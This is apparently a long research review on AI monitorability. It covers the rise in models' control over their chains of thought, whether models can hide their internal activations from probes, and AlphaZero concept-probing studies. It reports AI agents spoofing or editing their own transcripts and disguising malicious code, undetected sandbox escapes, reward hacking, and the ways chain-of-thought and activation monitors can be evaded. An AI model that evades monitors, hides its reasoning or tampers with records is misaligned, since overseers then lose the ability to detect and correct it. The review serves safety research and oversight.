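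These results are good evidence against the idea that monitorability can only decline, but they come from controlled repairs. Anwar and colleagues have not shown that the gains would survive another round of RL, or that the method would fix a problem that arose naturally in a stronger agent. The method also tends to make reasoning longer, so a developer who pays for every token will have to decide whether the gains are worth the added cost. Under the looser of two limits on how far its outputs could change, the undamaged GPT-OSS-120B went from an average of 71 sentences per science question to 115. The share of its chains of thought with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose only from 41.9% to 45.5%, which is within the margin of error.

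## How control over written reasoning changed during 2026

In March 2026, researchers from OpenAI and academia reported that reasoning models could barely control what they wrote in their chains of thought. Korbak had already given this inability as one of his two reasons why monitoring a model's reasoning works, but it was always likely to change as models improved. Six months later, OpenAI published results from the same test on newer models. Comparing the two sets of results is the most direct check so far on whether a finding about opacity carries over to more capable models.

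### The March result

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduces CoT-Control, a collection of over 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an established test, on a subject such as science or programming, with an instruction about the reasoning. The model might have to reason entirely in lowercase, avoid certain keywords, or add a given word to every sentence. The model's score is the percentage of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

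The researchers wanted to know whether a model with bad goals could shape its reasoning to mislead a monitor. They had no such models to test, so they tested whether models follow harmless instructions about their reasoning, such as writing it in lowercase or leaving out a word. A model that can't leave out a word when asked probably can't leave out a plan either. A high score is harder to interpret, because it shows that a model has a skill concealment would require, but not that it wants to conceal anything. The researchers also warn that a narrow set of instructions could make control look better or worse than it is.

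The 13 models tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They generally interpreted the instruction correctly, but often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking it and then kept breaking it. According to The Decoder, stronger models were more likely to mention the constraint even when instructed not to, which a monitor could easily detect.

Telling a model that someone was monitoring or evaluating it raised its score slightly. The researchers also used a program to search for prompts that would improve control. The prompts it found worked on the kinds of instruction used in the search but helped little with new kinds, such as an instruction to leave out the spaces between words.

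Larger models in two open-weight families had somewhat more control over their written reasoning, though the effect tapered off with size. Models that reasoned for longer had less control. In one open model with 7 billion parameters, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut the control score to less than a tenth of its starting value. Developers were increasing both reasoning time and reinforcement learning, so someone extrapolating from these results could reasonably have expected control to stay low. But the researchers said they did not know why control was low or whether it would stay low in more capable models. OpenAI committed to reporting the score for future frontier models as an early warning.

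The first sign that a little training could reduce the weakness came in April, when Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models on 240 examples of reasoning that followed instructions. Their average score on CoT-Control, whose tasks differed from the training examples, rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. That is still low, but 240 examples is very little training, so at least part of the weakness seems to have come from lack of practice rather than from a limit on what the models could learn.

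### From 1.7% to 60.9%

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, compares three of the company's models on chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and across the eight types of instruction. These figures aren't directly comparable with the March range because they cover only question-answering tasks and a single band of lengths.

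OpenAI compares chains of similar length because longer ones are harder to control. A chain counts as compliant only if every sentence follows the instruction, so each added sentence is another chance to fail, as each step was in the earlier example of a 20-step task. If a model had a 99% chance of complying in each sentence, independently of the others, it would succeed on about 61% of chains with 50 sentences but less than 1% of chains with 500.

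The same arithmetic makes the rise look less abrupt. If a chain of about 1,000 tokens has 50 sentences, the three scores correspond to slips in 7.8%, 3.6% and 1.0% of sentences. The slip rate roughly halved and then fell by a further factor of three or four, while the published score rose 36-fold. On the continuity view, a weakness like this should fade gradually over several releases, and the slip rate fits that pattern much better than the score does. A monitor would still use the score to judge how often a whole chain of thought would come out as instructed.

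Real failures don't all fit the constant slip rate that this calculation assumes. In one example from the system card, the models were instructed to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters in their reasoning. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning discussing whether and how to comply, but never complied. GPT-5.6 Sol resorted to symbols. Astra alternated its letters from the first word on. All three answered the question correctly. Some of the improvement therefore came from attempting the instruction at all.

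Matching chains by length may also understate the change. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an analysis from September 2026, points out that Astra compresses its reasoning, so 1,000 tokens from Astra can contain more work than 1,000 tokens from an older model.

AISI tested the two newer models separately and found that Astra obeyed in 93% of cases and Sol in 48%. Both rates are much higher than those OpenAI measured, so the absolute score depends on how the tester sets up the task, but the gap between the models is about 45 percentage points in both tests. AISI also found that control still fell sharply as the reasoning got longer.

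### Claude and GPT-6.2

*Astra is hard to monitor* reports that Anthropic's earlier Claude models had far more control over their written reasoning than OpenAI's models, and that Astra has now caught up with the Claude models. Control has not risen with every Claude release. Models in the larger Mythos class usually have more than those in the Opus class, but on one of the two prompts Mythos Preview showed more control than the later Mythos 5.1.

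The March finding was therefore never equally true of every developer's models. Even before Astra existed, the very low scores of OpenAI's models were not typical of all reasoning models, because Claude's scores were not as low.

OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to thezvi's account of its system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Monitors that could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning could still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

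### Monitors lost more to short reasoning than to controlled reasoning

Control matters because it might make reasoning less informative. OpenAI also measured how informative the reasoning was directly, by running Astra through the environments from *Monitoring Monitorability*. In one set of these tests, Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's at most lengths, even though nobody had told Astra to hide anything.

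OpenAI attributes most of the fall to Astra writing less. Astra's reasoning was often short, and it was empty or nearly empty more often than Sol's. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap between the two models largely closed in three environments but not in two others. In those two, the researchers had changed something about the task, and the change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification and did not reveal the influence.

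CoT-Control doesn't measure how much a model chooses to write. Its score rose as monitorability fell, so it worked as a warning, but most of the loss of monitorability in ordinary conditions seems to have come from shorter reasoning rather than greater control over it. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests in OpenAI's November 2026 study, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. Developers who brought the control score back down might therefore recover less monitorability than they hoped.

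Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better on Astra than on Sol. In two environments the improvement was real, because Astra's answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. OpenAI attributes some of the other gains to quirks in the tests. But when the monitor could see everything, Astra was generally harder to monitor than Sol.

### What had not changed

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could conceal reasoning it needed inside ordinary, unrelated text. Researchers asked the model to work secretly, during a programming task, on mathematics problems that it needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve the problems, but a monitor checking the whole record for irrelevant mathematics detected the work every time. So by September a model could follow unusual rules about how its reasoning looked, but in this test it could not hide a long calculation.

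OpenAI concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that a model can do without written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this, arguing that a model could use its chain of thought for the innocent-looking parts of a harmful task, much as a revolutionary could write train schedules in a notebook that the police will read. If so, the need for written reasoning would limit evasion only on tasks whose incriminating steps must themselves be written out. The paper also argues that mathematics is unusually hard to do without leaving traces, and that the monitor knew what to look for. OpenAI's result is good evidence that Astra cannot reliably conceal long reasoning, but weaker evidence about whether it could succeed occasionally or conceal reasoning that is easier to disguise.

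AISI found that Astra's reasoning also remained mostly readable, although it was more compressed than Sol's and contained more unclear phrases. AISI expects some of these phrases would make sense with the right context. It has preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible in the later turns of a long task, which its main test did not cover.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the findings about evasion come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade, so they mostly show what Astra can do. On OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. AISI likewise limits its findings on control to cases where a model was given explicit instructions, and has no figure for how often models shape their reasoning in ordinary use.

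### Forty minutes of mathematics without writing

Control and no-CoT capability rose together. AISI measures no-CoT capability with competition mathematics. It finds the problem difficulty at which a model succeeds half the time and expresses this as the time a strong student would need to solve such a problem. In September, AISI put Astra at 30.9 minutes and Sol at 3.6.

In December, Taylor and colleagues published AISI's wider report on monitorability. The accompanying blog post, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), bases its conclusions on pre-release tests of models. A Chinese news article about the report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the updated figures as about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 minutes for any model tested before it.

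The September estimate came with a warning that contamination might have inflated it. If some of the problems or their solutions were in Astra's training data, the model could have recalled answers instead of working them out. Recall would distort a test of unwritten reasoning much more than a test of whether the model can write in lowercase, because a model that remembers an answer has no reasoning to write down.

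OpenAI's tests suggest that contamination is not the whole explanation. When its researchers prevented the models from reasoning in text, Astra could do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models. Some of these tasks required an immediate numerical answer, so the model couldn't move its working into the answer. The evidence is therefore strong that no-CoT capability rose, but not that it rose about eightfold between Sol and Astra.

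The December report also includes a result on a different property for a recent Claude model. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 actually carried out succeeded without raising an alarm. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model that AISI calls DERWENT, whose developer it does not name.

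The 45% needs some context. AISI used a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. The figure also leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected successes made up

$$0.36 \times 0.45 \approx 0.16$$

or about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The result does show that an overseer who can no longer rely on written reasoning cannot assume that watching actions will make up for it.

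### The case that capability is the cause

When OpenAI released Astra, it could not fully explain the rise in control. Its researchers wrote in the system card that they were fairly confident that no significant direct pressure on the reasoning was involved, and quite confident that changes in architecture were not responsible. They had found that Astra's control rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models, and that control was correlated with capability without a chain of thought. Korbak, who was investigating the cause at OpenAI, said that this correlation was strong across a few generations of models, and attributed the fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence.

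The two abilities plausibly rise together because a model can write whatever it is told to only if it doesn't need the text to work out its answer. In another example from the system card, Astra was asked which official had been known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. Recalling a name takes no written steps, so the description didn't interfere with the answer.

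If no-CoT capability comes from a better base model, pretraining should predict it. Developers can measure progress in pretraining with perplexity, or more often its logarithm, which for a text of $N$ tokens is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values mean better predictions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91 on its main evaluation set. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve long-standing mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 40% for GPT-4 to 47% for that model.

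According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the published perplexity values barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period of almost three years, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Most of OpenAI's progress during that time came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. So OpenAI's models had become much more capable before March 2026, while one likely cause of their ability to solve problems without written reasoning had barely changed. Anyone who concluded from those years that written reasoning stays informative as models become more capable was generalising from an unusual kind of progress.

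Perplexity is an imperfect guide, however, because it does not measure the effects of later training and is hard to compare between models with different tokenizers or data. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text to test on. The researcher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, though thezvi doubts it.

### The November study and its critics

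In November OpenAI published a study of four possible causes. Lower perplexity and some changes in architecture improved models' reasoning without a chain of thought. RL and training data generated by other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI treats both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that together they suggest models become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

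This account is more mixed than September's, though the two don't strictly conflict. The September statement about architecture concerned control, while the November finding concerns no-CoT capability. But OpenAI had linked no-CoT capability to control, so an architectural change such as Astra's recurrent depth could have affected control indirectly.

The finding on RL more clearly failed to carry over from one training recipe to another, since control fell during RL in the small open model but rose in Astra. Length could explain some of the difference, because longer reasoning is harder to control and Astra often reasons briefly. What the models practised could also explain it.

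*Astra is hard to monitor* attributes much of the change to greater capability but argues that something else must have contributed. It estimates that Astra's general ability would account for solving 5-to-9-minute mathematics problems without writing, but Astra could solve 30-minute ones. The paper calls the unexplained remainder "dark matter". It adds that apparently nobody had predicted such a large fall in monitorability, that the effect of RL had reversed, and that OpenAI had made at least one relevant change to the architecture.

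These arguments differ in strength. The forecast fell strikingly short, but that finding relies on the one measurement that contamination may have inflated. The lack of a prediction is as much evidence about the forecasters as about the cause. The reversal under RL is harder to dismiss, as is the record of the Claude models, which had more control than OpenAI's models well before Astra. Both suggest that control depends on how a developer trains a model as well as on how capable the model is.

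The analysis mentions several possible causes of the change. Pretraining data may now contain many descriptions of AI companies monitoring chains of thought. OpenAI could also have put pressure on the reasoning, either indirectly or by accident, as Anthropic did. Anthropic's accident might also explain Claude's head start. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) points to a combination of factors. Reasoning models now work in more complex settings, where their reasoning blends with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line between text they train and text they leave alone. He also thinks that models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and that improved pretraining has made them more capable without any written reasoning.

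The cause matters a good deal for forecasts. If it is capability alone, every developer should expect the same loss, and according to the September analysis, it is doubtful that chain-of-thought monitoring would remain useful for another year without active improvement. If it is a particular dataset or reward, the developer could change it, and OpenAI says it is investigating whether future training runs can reverse the rise in control.

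Outsiders can do little to settle the question, because OpenAI has most of the evidence. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* also reports that around the start of October OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, who had been raising concerns that the company might be giving its models a new ability to hide their thinking. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and had not been dismissed for raising safety concerns. They dispute this account.

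OpenAI found that Astra's control over its written reasoning increased during RL, after pretraining had ended and the base model's perplexity was fixed. Better pretraining may have made that increase possible, but it can't be the whole cause. OpenAI could learn more by giving the same RL to base models with different perplexities, with and without model-generated data, and measuring control at regular intervals. If control rose only in the stronger base models, that would suggest capability was the main cause. If it rose in all of them, or only with the model-generated data, the training would be the more likely explanation.

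## Whether models will stay unable to hide their internal activations

As written reasoning becomes less informative, overseers are likely to rely more on activations. FAR.AI's Deception Team (2026) argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that methods which use a model's internal representations are more promising for catching deception than methods that see only its text and behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) provides some practical support, reporting a clear internal signal that accompanies cheating for a high score and probes that detect it.

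However, a probe is much less useful if the model can alter what it reads. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, point out that the success of probes rests on the assumption that models lack this control. The case for relying on probes in future runs as follows:

1. Current models cannot disguise their activations from white-box tools.
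2. Whatever causes this inability will persist in more capable models.
3. So white-box methods will go on working.

The argument fails without the second step, which is easy to leave out. Models' inability to hide their activations might come from having too little access to them, from training that doesn't reward altering what a probe detects, or from having no motive to hide them.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is a little too strong. The argument shows at most that models won't defeat the tools by disguising their activations, and tools can also fail when no model is hiding anything. When Baldelli and colleagues had models repeat one sentence throughout a conversation, safety probes' scores for that sentence drifted by tens of points on a 100-point scale, even when the feedback to the model was random.

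### Three meanings of "cannot"

The first premise could refer to any of three findings:

- *Inability under instruction*: a model fails to hide something in its activations when researchers ask it to.
- *Inability under training pressure*: a model still fails after training that rewards hiding.
- *Absence of attempts*: nobody has seen a model try.

None of these implies the others. A model might be able to hide its activations even if nobody has seen it try. One that fails when asked might succeed after a little training, since 240 examples were enough to improve models' control over their written reasoning.

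Current models do not have the second kind of inability, since researchers have shown that fine-tuning can teach models to evade activation monitors. The first premise is therefore plausible only for models that nobody has trained to hide their activations.

### What models can detect in themselves

A model that could not detect anything about its activations would find it hard to adjust them deliberately. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether Claude models could detect concepts planted in their activations. To get a vector for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations on "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey told the model that a "thought" might be injected into its activations, added the vector in some trials, and asked in every trial whether the model detected anything.

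With the best layer and strength of injection, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to notice one. When it succeeded, it reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. When Lindsey left the explanation out of the prompt and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injection.

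Lindsey told a reporter that the ability "emerged without training", according to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the experiment, did best, but performance did not closely follow capability among the other Claude models. Some older models were reluctant to take part, and versions trained to refuse less did better, so reluctance explains part of the older models' poor performance.

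*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts neurofeedback, a neuroscience method in which people watch a live reading of their own brain activity and learn to change it. The researchers chose a direction in a model's activation space, showed the model a series of sentences, each labelled 0 or 1 according to its activations along that direction, and asked it to predict the label of a new sentence. Llama-3.1-8B improved as it saw more examples. It did best when the direction had a clear meaning, such as morality, and worse when the direction accounted for little of the variation in its activations. It also fell well short of the best possible performance, and the researchers conclude that models can monitor only a small part of their activation space.

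*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to a model's internal belief states. Models could often report which belief was dominant, and altering those states changed their reports.

### Changing activations without changing the text

Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to write a new sentence that would get a given label, and the models often could. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that a model could do this without any access to its activations. If the sentences labelled 1 all describe kind acts, a model can get a 1 by describing another kind act.

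To rule this out, Aoki and colleagues kept the text fixed. The model repeated one sentence for 50 turns, and after each turn it saw a score computed from its activations. They told it to raise the score but not what the score measured. They ran 120 statistical tests across four models, three kinds of content and five depths, some using the probe's reading and others the model's own description of the sentence. The models showed significant control in 45 of the tests, but the effects were small and varied between models.

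To separate the possible explanations, Baldelli and colleagues had one model write sentences and scored them from a second model's activations as it processed them. A model with special access to its own activations should be able to move its own score further than an equally skilled model could. Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points on a 100-point scale, but it moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so its success seems to have come mostly from learning which sentences scored well.

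They then fixed the sentence and tested ten open-weight models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. A reading can drift simply because the conversation gets longer, so they also ran sessions with random scores. With both real and random scores, they told each model to raise the score in some sessions and to lower it in others. If $y$ is the average reading, their measure of control is

$$\bigl(y^{\text{raise}}_{\text{real}} - y^{\text{raise}}_{\text{random}}\bigr) - \bigl(y^{\text{lower}}_{\text{real}} - y^{\text{lower}}_{\text{random}}\bigr)$$

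If real scores raised the reading by three points under both instructions, the result would be zero, because the model would not be responding to the difference between them. The actual result was 1.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 for Qwen3.6-27B, 0.4 for Gemma-4-31B, and within 0.2 of zero for the other seven models. When the score came from safety probes, no model on average lowered it when instructed to, though Qwen3.5-27B could raise it by about a point.

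These results are the best support for the first premise, but they are limited to fairly small models that learn only from a score during a conversation.

### Thinking about bread on request

Models have far more control when the instruction names a concept. In another experiment, Lindsey told Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Their activations on the sentence moved towards that concept, and moved less when they were told not to think about it. Every model Lindsey tested could do this, regardless of capability.

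In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from this task and ran it on 25 open-weight models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. An instruction to think about a concept shifted Llama 3.1 8B's activations by 14 standard deviations of the normal variation between sentences, and GPT-OSS-20B's by 0.8. When told to think about a concept at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4, nearly all the models also got the order of the intensities right, but none could confine the concept to a particular layer. Gemma 3 27B could keep a concept active while factoring polynomials without getting more answers wrong, although the effect weakened on harder problems.

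When told not to think about a concept, most models reduced its presence in their activations to roughly the level it would have had if nobody had mentioned it. Kowalski and colleagues found that, in simple tasks like these, models instructed to control their activations could evade several kinds of activation monitor, though imperfectly. A monitor reading the transcript would have caught this because the transcript contained the instruction to hide the thought.

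So current models do not entirely have the first kind of inability either. The experiments set an easy task, though. A model does not need the concept of bread to copy out a sentence about a bus, so it can drop the concept. A deceptive model would have to hide a plan while still using it, and none of these experiments required a model to hide a concept that it needed for its task.

### Does control grow with capability?

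If access to activations improved steadily with capability, the second premise would be in trouble. The evidence so far is mixed.

Kowalski and colleagues combine six measures into a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model controls its activations. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weaker models in the test, scored highest at 0.54, while the 744-billion-parameter GLM 5.2 scored 0.27. Within most families, newer models scored lower. But control rose during the training of two Olmo models, even though nobody had trained them to control their activations. They scored between 0.09 and 0.23 early in pretraining, about 0.38 at the end of it, and 0.40 to 0.42 after further training.

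The neurofeedback results do not show a simple trend with model size either. In Aoki and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B showed significant control in 19 of 30 cases, and the larger Qwen3-32B in only 6. Baldelli and colleagues found no control in Qwen3-32B but some in two newer, slightly smaller Qwen models.

The two kinds of test also rank models differently. Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B were among the three models that could respond to a score in the neurofeedback test, but they came 23rd and 21st out of 25 on Kowalski and colleagues' benchmark. Qwen3.5-9B came third on that benchmark but showed no control in the neurofeedback test. Following a verbal instruction and learning from a score are probably different abilities, so a low result on one test is not good evidence about the other.

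The benchmark score is also a poor measure of hiding in particular, because it counts suppression only when a model pushes a concept *below* its usual level. A model that returned the concept exactly to its usual level would hide it perfectly but score no better than chance on suppression. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that control in newer models may have shifted to subtler forms that their benchmark does not detect.

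Current models have limited access to their own internal activations, which makes it harder to hide them deliberately, but there is no strong reason to expect this limit to last. Some researchers are trying to train models to explain their internal states faithfully, which could make the models easier to audit. Lindsey notes that awareness of these states might also help a model deceive. An AI agent that does interpretability research could also get around the limit by running the field's ordinary tools on a copy of itself.

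### Training can hide what a model cannot see

Training can make a probe unreliable even if the model never gains access to its own activations. Gradient descent changes the model's weights directly, so if the training reward depends on the probe's reading, the model can come to produce a different reading. Moths became camouflaged in a similar way, because birds ate the conspicuous ones, even though a moth cannot see its wings as a bird does.

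The main protection against models learning to hide their internal activations is currently that ordinary training scores only their outputs, not what a probe would find inside them. Pachocki relies on the same protection for written reasoning, but it is stronger for activations because developers can make a model useful without scoring them.

Models can get better at controlling their activations even without an incentive to hide them. This control increased during the training of the Olmo models, although nothing rewarded it, perhaps as a by-product of learning to follow instructions.

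A developer could remove this protection by using the probe in training. Goodfire's signal for reward hacking makes this tempting, because a developer who could detect cheating so easily might want to penalise it. The penalty would also favour models whose cheating no longer produces the signal, as Yudkowsky warned about detectors in general. Removing flagged transcripts from the training data, or using a probe to choose between versions of a model, would create weaker pressure of the same kind.

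Kowalski and colleagues recommend that developers not train models against activation monitors or against their benchmark, because such training might hide the capability without removing it. Pachocki hopes to scale up the training of monitors with access to a network's internals. This is compatible with Kowalski and colleagues' advice as long as developers do not use the monitors' outputs in the model's reward.

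### Whether models have a motive

Some agents already tamper with evidence when they expect someone to judge them by it. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes what the evaluation group METR found when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The agents extensively researched how to spoof, edit or delete their own transcripts because they believed that a scorer would read them, though no such scorer existed. METR found small, successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

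Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes another case, from AISI's own testing. An agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, and when someone pointed this out, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Nobody had specifically prompted it to deceive anyone.

In both cases the agents tampered with text. No attempt to tamper with activations is known, but this is weak evidence that none has occurred, because investigators have hardly looked. Henry notes that neither METR's 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack nor OpenAI's 51-page report uses the word "activation". By those accounts, nobody read the model's activations during the attack, and METR could not query the model afterwards.

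Researchers who examined activations have found things that the written reasoning left out. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that in one test Claude Opus 4.6 did not mention that the scenario might be artificial, but a tool that translates activations into English showed that it represented the scenario as constructed. The model was therefore probably not hiding this thought successfully, but the result is equally consistent with it being unable to hide the thought and with it having no reason to.

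A model would probably gain a motive to hide its activations once it learned that people read them and that the readings affect its score or its release. Developers already use activation probes as safeguards in their products and publish papers about them, and later models will train on those papers. A mistaken belief about a scorer was enough to motivate the agents that edited their transcripts. An agent with a similar belief about a probe would have the same motive, but it would know much less about how to act on it.

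### How far the lesson of written reasoning applies

The share of chains of thought that OpenAI's models could shape on instruction rose from under 2% to over 60% within three models. Control over activations may not follow the same path, because models can control text much more easily. They are trained on huge numbers of requests to write in a particular style or leave something out, and they can reread what they have written and adjust what they write next. They get no comparable practice with activations, and they are not normally shown what a probe reads.

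Hiding a thought in activations also differs from leaving it out of text. A model can omit a step from its written reasoning if it can do that step internally, but the step must then exist somewhere in its activations. To conceal it there, the model would have to represent it in a form that a probe does not detect. Overseers can respond by retraining the probe if they have examples where they know what the model is thinking. They can also keep some probes out of the model's training and read activations at several depths. Kowalski and colleagues suggest aiming probes at layers or types of token that models control poorly, since current models have diffuse control over their activations and cannot target a single layer.

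Some of the lesson from written reasoning also applies to activations. Researchers do not know why models have so little control over their activations, just as they could not explain the low control over written reasoning in March 2026. Newer open-weight models score lower on the benchmark, but this is only mildly reassuring, because control over written reasoning also fell in one small model during reinforcement learning and later rose during the training of GPT-6 Astra.

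Training against probes would remove much of the difference between text and activations. It would reward the model for shaping its probe readings, as training now does for its text, even if the model never saw the readings. Of the three possible causes of the inability, the absence of such training is the easiest for developers to preserve, by keeping probe readings out of the reward and out of decisions about training data. A policy alone will probably not be enough, since OpenAI accidentally broke its own rule against grading written reasoning.

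## Unfamiliar concepts and awareness of being tested

Even if no model learns to disguise its activations, white-box tools could still work as designed but give less useful readings. A tool might detect concepts that people don't have. Researchers might also check a tool on cases that the model recognises as tests, and its success on those cases might not carry over to ordinary use. The most direct evidence on unfamiliar concepts comes from chess.

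### A chess program that never saw a human game

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Its network, combined with a search through possible moves, plays better than any person. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked whether the network had nevertheless arrived at human chess concepts. AlphaZero was a harder test than the image and language networks in which other researchers had found recognisable concepts, because those networks had learned from human data and did not outperform people.

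Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose designers wrote rules for scoring features such as threats, mobility and king safety. McGrath and colleagues added 116 of their own, most of them simpler. They trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training. For concepts with a numerical value, they scored each probe by

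$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

where $c_m$ is the concept's value in position $m$, $\hat{c}_m$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

The probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position scored above 0.75 halfway through the trained network. Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the raw board position, so the network was partly computing them. A second training run gave very similar results.

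The match with human concepts was incomplete. Probes for a few concepts, mostly about pawns, had little success at any layer. Information about threats was easiest to read in an early layer and became harder to read in later ones, so a probe placed only near the output would have missed much of it. In all 12 of the extreme errors where the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rules don't have to account for a half-finished exchange of queens because its search will play the exchange out, whereas AlphaZero's network has to account for some of it.

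McGrath and colleagues caution that a successful probe may have detected something that only accompanies the human concept. They add that researchers can't always settle this by changing one concept at a time. For example, if a queen is shielding its king, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. These probes could also detect only concepts that people already had and could define.

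### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that people did not have. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it considered and rejected. They then used these comparisons, which required no human labels, to look for a direction in the activations that separated the chosen line from the rejected ones and involved as few activations as possible.

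Most of the directions the researchers found were not useful, so they applied two filters. First, they tested whether another network could learn each concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. Second, they kept only the concepts that were better described using patterns from AlphaZero's own games than patterns from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 1.7% of the original candidates survived.

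Four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the earlier study, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each player first attempted puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players' scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%.

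With four puzzles per concept, these percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. The fourth player improved by a single puzzle. The experiment had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary positions instead, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The results are therefore encouraging evidence that people can learn such concepts, but they don't measure precisely how well people learn them.

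One of the concepts involved improving the player's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a small pawn move, which weakened Black's position enough for White to give up a queen profitably several moves later. Provoking a pawn move with a bishop is familiar, but Schut and colleagues thought that combining it with a planned queen sacrifice for long-term advantage might be new. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

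One grandmaster failed to learn another concept, which involved gaining space while leaving the opponent a material advantage. The grandmaster had found AlphaZero's move in one of the practice puzzles but missed a similar idea in the final test. Schut and colleagues suggest that people and AlphaZero prioritise the same considerations differently. If so, an overseer could recognise every consideration in a system's plan and still misjudge what the system would do.

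### How far chess resembles language

This work gives some support to both sides in the dispute over alien concepts. AlphaZero seems to have learned concepts that were new to some of the best players in the world, which fits the far end of Olah's curve, but those players could learn some of them quickly. The study doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts people could learn, because its method kept only those that another network learned readily. Many of the 97.6% that failed the first filter may have been well-known ideas or quirks of a single position, rather than concepts beyond human understanding.

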